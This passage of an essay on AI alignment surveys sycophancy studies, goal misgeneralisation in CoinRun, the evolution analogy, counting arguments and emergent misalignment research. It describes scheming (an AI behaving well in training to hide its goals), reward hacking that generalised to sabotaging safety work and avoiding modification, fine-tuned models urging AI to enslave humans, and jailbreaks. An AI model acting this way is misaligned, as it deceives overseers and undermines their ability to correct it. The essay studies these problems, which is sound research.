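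Another commenter wondered whether this matters if the aim is only an honest, corrigible AI that helps build the next one. Concepts that people can be wrong about may be good enough when nobody optimises very hard. Gao found this plausible and said his argument was about really superhuman systems.

### Which concept comes first

Description length doesn't reflect the order in which a model learns things, and Tyre thought this order might favor the intended concept. Early in training, an AI has no clear model of the rating process, whereas "don't hurt people" is an easier and more natural idea. By the time it understands its raters in detail, it may already care about people. Tyre even considered a scenario, which he called bizarre, in which such an AI gives the raters the mistaken answers they want, so that training has nothing to correct and leaves its values unchanged.

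He also noticed that his hope requires the AI to generalise by the right amount. From separate penalties for stabbing and shooting people, it must learn a general respect for their bodies, or it will find some new way of harming them. But it must not generalise so far that it learns the rule behind all the penalties, which is to do what gets good ratings.

Wentworth replied that the more generally intelligent an AI is, the more it relies on explicit models and planning, which leaves less room for early instincts. He agreed that much depends on how the AI develops. If it becomes dangerous only after training, because people find better ways to use it, more of its early instincts may survive.

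Human evolution gives Tyre's view some support. Natural selection failed to make people want as many descendants as possible, but it did make them care about status, and this concern carries over well to careers that didn't exist when it evolved. A crude selection process can evidently make people care about an abstract concept. Tyre acknowledged that he might be counting status as a success only because people ended up caring about it, since nobody chose it as a target in advance.

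Today's language models don't fit his picture of early training very well. They are trained on text about human raters and their biases before anyone rates their answers, so they may already have the concept of a rating process. But ordinary text contains many examples of people being helpful or honest and little about how a particular company's raters go wrong, which should make the intended concept easier for training to use at first. Training would still reward modelling the raters later on.

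### Sycophancy as a test

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with their beliefs, even false ones. It can partly test whether models learn their raters' errors, since raters who like being told they are right will reward it. When an update made ChatGPT more flattering in 2025, OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying that training had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

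Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight bias can grow. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual method gives each answer a score r such that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training then favors high-scoring answers while keeping the model close to the original. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Agreement with false beliefs becomes more common exactly when the original model's agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than its corrections.

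In a hypothetical example, raters prefer agreement to correction 52.5% of the time, so agreement scores 0.1 higher. If the original model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, training raises this to 54% with β = 10 and to about 90% with β = 30. If the model instead starts out agreeing only 1% of the time, the rate reaches only 2.7% with β = 10. As Shapira and colleagues note, training has little to amplify when a model is already confident of the truth. In their experiments, agreement often scored higher, and these higher scores predicted which way a model's behaviour would shift.

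Real raters' bias towards agreement seems to be modest and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, which uses raters from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and deserved agreement. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

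Models also become sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. One test pressed the models to abandon correct answers in mathematics and medicine, another measured agreement with users' opinions, and a third looked at advice, including advice to people an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons between models and tests, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

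Most of the sycophancy was already present after training on example conversations. That training raised the score of a model called Tülu 3 on the advice test from 47.5% to 74.5%, and preference training then left it at 73.7%. On the opinion test, however, preference training raised the model's score from 84.8% to 92.0%. On some measures the models were already fairly sycophantic after pretraining, which fits Gao's point that predicting human text means learning how people behave.

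This weakens the usual explanation that raters teach models to flatter, but doesn't rule it out. More capable models wrote many of the example conversations, and those models had been through preference training themselves, so the conversations may have passed on some of the raters' bias. Yang and colleagues couldn't check this. They did find that the preferred answers in all three models' preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, as measured by a direction in the models' activations associated with sycophancy. Ratings therefore favor sycophancy, as Wentworth's argument predicts, though the effect on these models was small.

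A model can also be sycophantic without having the rating process as a goal. It may agree with people out of a narrow habit, picked up from human conversation, without any general aim of winning approval. A better test would train a model on ratings from people with several known weaknesses, where the ratings reveal only some of those weaknesses. A model that aimed for the raters' approval and knew enough about them should also exploit the remaining weaknesses, whereas one that had only learned to agree with people would have no reason to.

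### Better ratings and better-informed raters

The most obvious remedy is to make fewer predictable mistakes in the feedback. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the way a question is worded affects the quality of the answer. Asking people which of two options they prefer given a particular argument may work better than just asking which they prefer. The bias towards agreement was nearly absent from one of the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, which supports the general idea. But the collections differed in both their questions and their raters, so it is hard to say which was responsible.

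AI systems can also help with rating or do it themselves, but they introduce their own errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge grade answers for qualities they had chosen as likely to favour agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and used the grades to train a small model. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those qualities down. Randomly chosen qualities moved behaviour in both directions. Errors like these are predictable because they follow from written instructions that another model could learn.

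Developers can correct for an error once they have noticed and measured it. For example, Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty on agreement that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. ARC considered a remedy for false reports about the diamond that doesn't require developers to spot each mistake. An AI that simulates a human gives the same answer whenever two situations look the same to a human, so developers could reward answers that vary more.

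Tyre asked what would happen if raters knew everything. Wentworth agreed that the pressure to learn the rating process would go away, because the ratings and the intended concept would never differ during training. Tyre then suggested that it might be enough for raters to know everything the AI knows. Wentworth said only "maybe", and added that anyone with that much access to an AI's thoughts should probably set its goal directly. He also said that even with all-knowing raters, it would be unclear whether the AI wants people to be happy or wants them to be rated as happy.

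## Whether a system trained towards a goal comes to hold it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that training would not give a model the intended goal even if the raters never made a mistake and the model therefore gained nothing by learning their errors. They make the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### The argument premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

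1. Training selects behaviour. Gradient descent adjusts a model according to its outputs, and no part of the process specifies a goal.
2. Many internal goals would produce the same behaviour during training.
3. Nothing ensures that the goal a model ends up with is the intended one.
4. The difference shows in new situations, or once the system is capable enough to have new options.

If all four hold, a system could do everything its builders wanted throughout training and later use the same skills to pursue something else.

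In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner, and they think a mixture of many such preferences is most likely. Any of these could lead it to paint the barn. But if an AI that liked approving looks became much more capable, it might find ways to get them that don't involve barns.

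Few people dispute that training selects behaviour or that different goals can produce the same behaviour, although it is less clear how many of those goals a real network would learn. The third premise shows only that training may produce the wrong goal, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares believe it almost certainly will.

Probability theory helps to show what is missing. Let g be a goal and D the behaviour that training rewarded. Then

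P(g | D) ∝ P(D | g) · P(g)

If two goals lead to exactly the same behaviour, P(D | g) is the same for both. Which goal is more likely then depends only on P(g), meaning how readily this kind of training produces each goal. Researchers call this tendency an *inductive bias*. Ambiguous training data do little harm if the bias strongly favours the intended goal, but correct feedback on those data won't help if it favours a proxy. Pessimists therefore need a reason to think the bias is unfavourable, and they have looked for one in experiments on small agents, in human evolution and in the number of possible goals.

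### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early experimental demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

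The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same amount in training, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

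This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's movements: that it pursues some goal, or that it follows a fixed routine. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, compared with about 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost.

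The agent's score in CoinRun is weak evidence about its goal. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the same way still picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, presumably because the coin often lay in its path. A baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the first agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

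"Go right" describes only part of the system, because the agent's two components learned different proxies for getting the coin. The *actor* chose the agent's moves, and the *critic* estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials that reached it.

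Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying.

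Another agent learned to find a yellow line, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to call this a mistake except by reference to what the agent's builders intended.

### How much variety the training needs

The failure in CoinRun was fairly easy to prevent. When just 2% of the training levels (2,000 in a run of 100,000) had coins in random places, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and a larger share helped further. Rohin Shah, who proposed the term "goal misgeneralisation", and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that the coins didn't have to be scattered over the whole level. An agent trained with coins at random places in the rightmost fifth could find them anywhere.

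*CoinRun* tested a different remedy. Its agent kept learning in levels where the coin was in new places, but received no information about reward there. It would go back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Unlabelled experience of new situations can apparently help, though here the researchers had already built an algorithm for the purpose.

The problem was harder to correct in mazes, where an agent that always found cheese in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

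Both remedies for CoinRun also depended on the researchers knowing to separate the coin from the right-hand wall. A developer who wants a model to be honest even when nobody could catch it lying needs examples in which the model believes nobody could catch it and the honest answer still gets the reward. Such examples are possible, but they are harder to make than levels with a coin in the middle.

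CoinRun is also limited as evidence about language models because its agents start with random parameters and learn from a single game. They have no concept of a coin before training, so the experiment can't show what training does to a model that already has the right concept.

### The comparison with human evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes for their success in spreading copies of themselves, which biologists call *inclusive genetic fitness*. Humans came to want things that used to go with fitness, such as sweet food, sex and status, rather than fitness itself. People now use contraception and eat calorie-free sweeteners. Sperm and egg banks offer a chance to have hundreds of offspring, but few people try to donate.

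Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an informal online poll asking whether people would pay a dollar to have a million children born the next year each carry one of their chromosomes. By evolution's measure, that is worth as much as having tens of thousands of children. Only about 51% of more than 1,500 respondents accepted, and the share fell to 30% when the price rose to $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll very seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

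*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses squirrels to explain how such proxies arise. To hoard nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, a squirrel would have to understand winter, food and mating, and how they are connected. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could have understood this, and an instinct to hide nuts was much easier for selection to find. On this account, gradient descent would likewise strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time. A superintelligence trained this way would probably pass through a stage with many shallow drives and inherit a mixture of goals from it.

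Quintin Pope thinks the comparison is badly misleading, partly for the reason Carlsmith gives. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not give them a motive to pursue it, whereas fine-tuning can work on concepts, such as honesty, that a language model already has. Pope compares natural selection to trying to direct a plane to a particular airport by adjusting only the shape of its fuselage before take-off.

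Pope also argues that the comparison with evolution matches up the wrong things. Evolution changes the genome, which determines how a brain learns, and each brain then learns from its own experience. The genome therefore corresponds to the code that runs the training, and the brain's connections correspond to a model's parameters. Comparing ancient and modern people means comparing two sets of brains that learned from different data, not watching one trained system move into a new environment. On Pope's account, people like ice cream because they have eaten it and their reward circuits responded. He concludes that developers shouldn't reward bad actions, though he admits that this isn't easy.

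### The pessimists' answer

One answer is that our ancestors did have some very useful concepts, such as that of a grandchild. The number of surviving grandchildren tracks fitness much better than a liking for sugar does, yet few people organise their lives around having as many grandchildren as possible. Having a suitable concept evidently wasn't enough for selection to make it the dominant goal.

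This may be because planning for grandchildren took too much thought to be worthwhile, or because the genome had no simple way to refer to a concept that each brain has to learn for itself. The second obstacle is much smaller for gradient descent, which adjusts the same parameters that hold the concept. So the example suggests that having the concept doesn't guarantee success, though it may still help a great deal.

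In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but think one important difference makes training less likely to produce real friendliness. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. The 405 billion parameters of the language model Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. In their view, the small genome limited natural selection to simple tricks, and the simplest way to build an animal that seemed friendly was sometimes to build one that was friendly. Gradient descent can fit a vast number of separate conversational patterns into a model, so real friendliness is less necessary for the model to seem friendly.

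They add that a model can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. This is a good reason not to expect a model to become friendly just by predicting friendly people. But it doesn't answer Pope's point that developers can train on the concept directly. Because models have so many parameters, gradient descent can also control their contents in far more detail than evolution could control the contents of human brains.

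*IABIED Book Review*, a January 2026 review of the book, finds the evolution analogy more relevant than Pope does. Training on human preferences uses a second model to predict people's ratings. This model somewhat resembles a genome, which fixes an animal's reward circuits before the animal starts learning. However, developers can examine a faulty ratings model and replace it during training, which evolution could never do.

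Other critics deny that evolution failed. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness describes how strongly selection acts, so people were never "trained" to want it. A pessimist can reply that the same is true of AI training, where a reward strengthens whatever produces it. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's standard, since it multiplied our numbers instead of wiping us out. This is fair about the past, but reliable contraception is recent, and birth rates have since fallen below replacement level in much of the world.

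Animal breeding may be a closer comparison, because breeders choose a trait they want and keep checking for it. People bred wolves into dogs, and most dogs are friendly even in cities very unlike the places where their ancestors lived. But the comparison may not hold for an AI that can outwit its developers, since no dog has been able to outwit its breeder.

The evolution analogy shows that selection for one thing can produce a capable mind that wants other things. But evolution is a single case, and it works quite differently from gradient descent, so the analogy can't tell us how likely AI training is to have the same result. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers an extended metaphor instead of a testable theory. This criticism seems too harsh about the analogy's logic, but fair about the confidence they derive from it.

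### Counting the possible goals

Pessimists also argue that an AI could have any of a vast range of goals, and that only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless there is a good reason to expect training to produce one of those few, they argue, it will probably produce one of the others. *Counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, calls this kind of reasoning a *counting argument*.

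Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They take the example of a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 sample problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that answer every sample correctly is

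19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give nonsense on new problems, and one picked at random would get about one in 20,000 right. Yet networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

Trained networks generalise even though they can represent functions that fit the training set and fail elsewhere. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set and no better than chance on other examples. They lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Gradient descent evidently has a strong inductive bias towards solutions that generalise, and counting the alternatives does not account for it.

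A reader commenting on the essay gave a simpler illustration. Someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and sees 600 heads. The data make it very likely that the coin's bias is within about 0.03 of 0.6. Almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong, but it would be silly to conclude from this that an estimate near 0.6 is probably wrong too.

### What to count

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the argument, which counts settings of the parameters instead of functions. Suppose a network's parameters hold n bits and a certain function needs only k of them. The other n − k bits can then take any values, so the number of settings that produce this function is

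2^(n − k)

A function that takes 20 fewer bits to specify has about a million (2²⁰) times as many settings. Correct addition takes few bits, whereas a table of random answers takes far more. The corrected count therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, so the objection about generalisation no longer applies.

This count's implications for goals are much less clear. One defender wrote that under every reasonable weighting he had tried, the unwanted ways of generalising still greatly outweighed the wanted ones. But he gave no calculation, and doing one seems to require knowing how many bits each goal takes up in a real network.

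His opponent pointed to CoinRun agents that learned to pursue the coin when it was placed randomly in 2% of levels. Astronomically many strange rules also fit those levels but differ elsewhere, and the agents presumably learned to pursue the coin because that rule is simpler. Language models also follow instructions in languages that were absent from their instruction training. An argument that you never get what you train for would seem to rule out these successes. The opponent still didn't think alignment was solved, because the simplest goal that fits the data need not be the intended one.

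The comparison with overfitting also has a weakness. An overfitted network fails on new examples of the same kind as its training data, but the original CoinRun agent did very well on new levels of the same kind and failed only when the coin moved. A bias towards solutions that generalise to new examples of the same kind doesn't favour one goal over another if both generalise that way. Belrose and Pope can reply that training performance often predicts performance on noticeably different data, as John Miller and colleagues found for a wide variety of tasks.

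Another reply is that networks generalise well today partly because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent overfitting. It was reasonable to worry about overfitting before those methods existed, and nobody has done comparable work on the selection of goals.

### Whether there is a goal to select

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a definite goal. They distinguish *goal realism*, the view that a goal inside a system explains its behaviour, from *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals just summarises patterns of behaviour. On the reductionist view, training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations the system is likely to meet, not pick one hidden goal out of billions.

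They describe a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the one with the lowest score. Its explicit objective is to avoid lawsuits, but they don't expect it to blackmail administrators or hack its own server, even with an enormous number of plans to choose from. It would more likely choose a plan that happens to fool the scoring system, such as one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. An objective inside a system can thus have little to do with the system's behaviour as a whole.

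This is a useful warning against treating every internal score as a desire. However, pessimists can restate their worry without mentioning hidden goals. A frog that snaps at any small dark dot will eat well in a pond but badly in a laboratory full of pellets, whether or not there is a fact about what it "really" wants. A very capable AI is likely to meet situations that its own abilities have created, and nobody can provide examples of all of those in advance.

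### Good behaviour as a strategy

A more serious problem arises if an AI understands its own training. Suppose the barn-painting AI wants a world full of bright colours, knows that its developers will modify it if they find out, and expects to have much more freedom later. It then has a good reason to paint the barn exactly as they want. This is one form of *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims so that it can pursue them later.

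For an AI to behave well in training as a strategy, it must care about something beyond its current task, understand that training could change its goals, and expect good behaviour to protect them until it gets a worthwhile opportunity to act on them. *IABIED Book Review* compares such an AI to people who would refuse a treatment that made them care only about genetic fitness, because it would stop them pursuing what they care about now.

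Scheming widens the range of goals that fit the training data. In the CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random distinguished an agent that wanted the coin from one that only wanted to go right, because the second agent missed some of the rewards. A strategic agent that only wanted to go right would fetch the coin wherever it was for as long as it thought it was still in training, so more varied training levels wouldn't expose it. In his report on scheming, Carlsmith therefore argues that schemers could have a very wide range of goals and still earn high reward, whereas models that aren't scheming need fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope were responding to this argument in particular.

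A calculation with invented numbers shows how strategic behaviour weakens the evidence from tests. Suppose that a model is equally likely to have the intended goal or to be scheming, and that a model with the intended goal passes every test. If a schemer gives itself away in 1% of tests, independently each time, the chance that it passes 500 in a row is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066

After 500 passes, the probability that the model is a schemer has therefore fallen from 50% to about 0.7%. But if the schemer recognises every test, it always passes too, and the probability stays at 50% however many tests are run. Real cases would be somewhere in between. Slips are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises one test will often recognise others like it, so repeating similar tests provides less evidence than the formula suggests.

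*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of the book, calls its chapter on evolution great but notes that the chapter almost entirely ignores the possibility of scheming, where an AI behaves well as a means to some other end. The omission is odd, since scheming makes the case for pessimism considerably stronger.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poorly suited to long chains of strategic reasoning. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching.

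Neither point seems strong enough to support such a low figure. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 can perform about 500 sequential steps per token, and a model that writes out its reasoning can perform many more. Language models also routinely reverse an answer because of a single word, such as "not".

A participant in the discussion raised the better objection that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its false story. If training favours quick computations, this should make scheming less likely, though the participant thought the effect might be tiny. The participant also pointed out that people who worry about very powerful AI already assume that it can plan and deceive. A random network may be unlikely to have those abilities, but that doesn't reduce the risk once training has produced them.

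Scheming makes the pessimists' argument harder to refute, because they can discount good behaviour. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count bad behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Probability theory supports him, because if failing a test would be evidence of scheming, passing it must be at least slight evidence against scheming. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the model could have recognised the test. A CoinRun agent certainly couldn't, so its behaviour is good evidence about what it had learned.

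### Which premises depend on unmeasured facts

We know without measurement that training scores outputs and that different goals can produce the same outputs. The case for pessimism depends on how strong the third premise is, which is a question about the inductive bias of gradient descent. Pope and Carlsmith expect this bias to favour concepts the model already has, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to favour whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour. Both views could be right if using an existing concept is the easiest way to improve behaviour.

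To measure the bias, researchers could take a model that already has both an intended concept and a proxy, train many copies on correct feedback that fits both, and count how many copies follow each one when the two give different answers. They would need to repeat this with proxies of different complexity and with larger models. Language models have made such experiments possible, but no one has established a general rule that predicts the result for a new goal or a much more capable system. Even in simple games, a little variety in training was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal in the coin game, but the maze game needed much more, and no theory predicted the amounts.

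The fourth premise depends partly on gradient descent and partly on how exact a goal has to be. Carlsmith notes that image classifiers are useful in practice even though they can be fooled by doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person. He thinks an AI's motives could similarly be rather alien and still lead it to reject every opportunity to seize power that it actually gets. Nobody has measured whether motives that are good enough at one level of ability remain good enough at the next.

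The most important unknown about scheming is whether a model acquires the intended goal before it understands its training. If it does, its strategic behaviour would protect that goal. If it first acquires a different long-term goal, later training may teach it only to hide that goal. Researchers can save copies of a model throughout training and test when each ability appears. But finding out what goal the model had when it began to understand its situation would require a method that doesn't rely on its behaviour.

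## What current language models show about training for intended goals

Unlike the agents in CoinRun, language models have concepts of honesty, harm and villainy before developers start to shape their behaviour, so they are a better test of whether training can turn a chosen concept into a goal. The most informative experiments train a model on something narrow and then test it in situations the training didn't cover.

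### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the published paper, reports that the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so over 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. Most of the model's answers to those questions were still acceptable, so the training hadn't made it consistently misaligned.

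*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write thousands of user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

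Two results count against the idea that models become broadly misaligned because any further training wears away their safety training. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It gave some harmful answers in a few narrow areas from the start, but became broadly misaligned only after training on wrong answers.

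Wang and colleagues then produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A model that learns from written examples might pick up traces of a malicious author from the text, but a reward is a single number and conveys much less. They therefore inferred that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

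The broad lesson might be easier to learn than the narrow one because more parameter settings implement it. "Give bad advice" and "give bad advice about cars" both fit a training set that consists entirely of questions about cars, but the narrow rule also has to specify the subject. If that took 10 extra bits, the broad rule would have 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many settings.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried a range of training schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a way to teach a model the task without making it misbehave elsewhere. They found no strong run in which the model learned the task equally well and behaved better on other questions. A narrow solution may still exist, and they tested only one dataset. They could also partly predict which questions would go wrong from the model's internal activations before the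 narrow training began, so the outcome depended partly on what the model had already learned.

### The character behind the answers

OpenAI's explanation is that the training strengthens a *persona*, a character with stable traits that a language model can produce. The helpful assistant is one persona, and a model learns many others from the stories, interviews and arguments in its pretraining data. Someone who deliberately gives dangerous advice about brakes is probably malicious in other ways too. A model that has learned this from human text may therefore become malicious more generally when it is trained to give such advice.

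Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that became more active in the misaligned models. The most important one normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and changing its activity changed how misaligned the models were. The reasoning that o3-mini wrote out before answering occasionally mentioned a "bad boy persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

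Models can also report that they have become misaligned. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to 800 trivia questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71. These figures measure the models' worst behaviour, because the researchers kept only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. The models' ratings of their own misalignment also rose from near zero to 0.62, although nobody had shown them examples of their behaviour.

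Training on the correct trivia answers then reduced the self-ratings to 0.14 but harmfulness only to 0.43. The largest model recovered almost completely, while the self-ratings of the two smaller ones made them look much safer than they were. A model's self-ratings are therefore somewhat informative about its character, but they can be too favourable just after developers have tried to fix a problem.

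As an alternative to the persona account, Costa and Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. On this account, training may make the model worse at maintaining all its characters rather than select the villain. Both accounts could be partly right. Costa and Vicente's explanation seems less able to account for why the same few features predict misalignment across different datasets, but a model damaged in this way would be harder to train toward any character, good or bad.

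### Good news or bad news

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, thought emergent misalignment might be very good news. They had feared that training would produce good behaviour only in isolated areas, in a system whose goals were otherwise unrelated to ours. But if training on a few thousand bad answers can shift a model's whole character, training on a modest number of good ones might shift it towards goodness in general. Training would then act on the concept of goodness that the model had learned from people.

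In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples, its misalignment score was back to 0%. That is far too little data to teach a model what decency is, so the training must have drawn on something the model already had.

This supports Pope and Carlsmith, who expect training to favour existing concepts, and it also shows that training can strengthen a concept that nobody chose. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious as well. In a follow-up that Astral Codex Ten describes, researchers trained a model to call birds by their 19th-century names, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women. Both results seem predictable in hindsight, but it would have been hard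 to list all such results in advance. If 120 examples can repair a model's character, a small amount of bad data can presumably spoil it.

How a model generalises depends partly on the apparent reason for the behaviour it is trained on. Training a model to write insecure code didn't make it broadly misaligned when the user in the examples asked for the code for a cybersecurity class. The code was just as insecure, but a helpful teacher might have written it.

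*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training signal by a route its designers did not intend. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which a pretrained Claude model learned, through further training, to cheat on coding tasks. According to a summary by Particle News, the cheating generalised to sabotaging safety work, cooperating with hackers and behaving well to avoid being modified. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then improved the model's conduct in conversation but left it misaligned when it worked on code or acted as an agent.

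Anthropic also told the model in its instructions that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment fell by roughly 75 to 90%. This is hard to explain if training strengthens only the rewarded acts, because the acts were much the same in both cases. It makes sense if training also strengthens whatever character the acts suggest, since cheating with permission doesn't suggest a very bad character. Developers can use this, but they have to foresee how a model will interpret the acts they reward.

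Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broader misalignment. Data written by people also had milder effects than synthetic data, causing broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

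### Rules that models know but don't always follow

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its training taught it to refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post from February 2026, treats the long history of jailbreaks as a test of whether models adopt the rules they learn. It considers only obviously harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. No rater would have rewarded a helpful answer to these, so the training signal was correct. A model that has read much of the internet should also know that such help is wrong, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Yet each time developers fix one jailbreak, people find others.

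The post concludes that models probably understand the rule "don't help people cause serious harm" but have learned narrower proxies that produced refusals during training. That would be a failure of inner alignment. The rule is simple, common in human writing and heavily reinforced, so alignment by default should work for it if it works for any goal.

One commenter objected that the argument treats a language model as a single agent. A model can produce many personas, and only the personas have anything like preferences, so the commenter compared asking whether a language model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed. Many jailbreaks work by getting a different persona to answer, which leaves the helpful assistant persona as well aligned as before.

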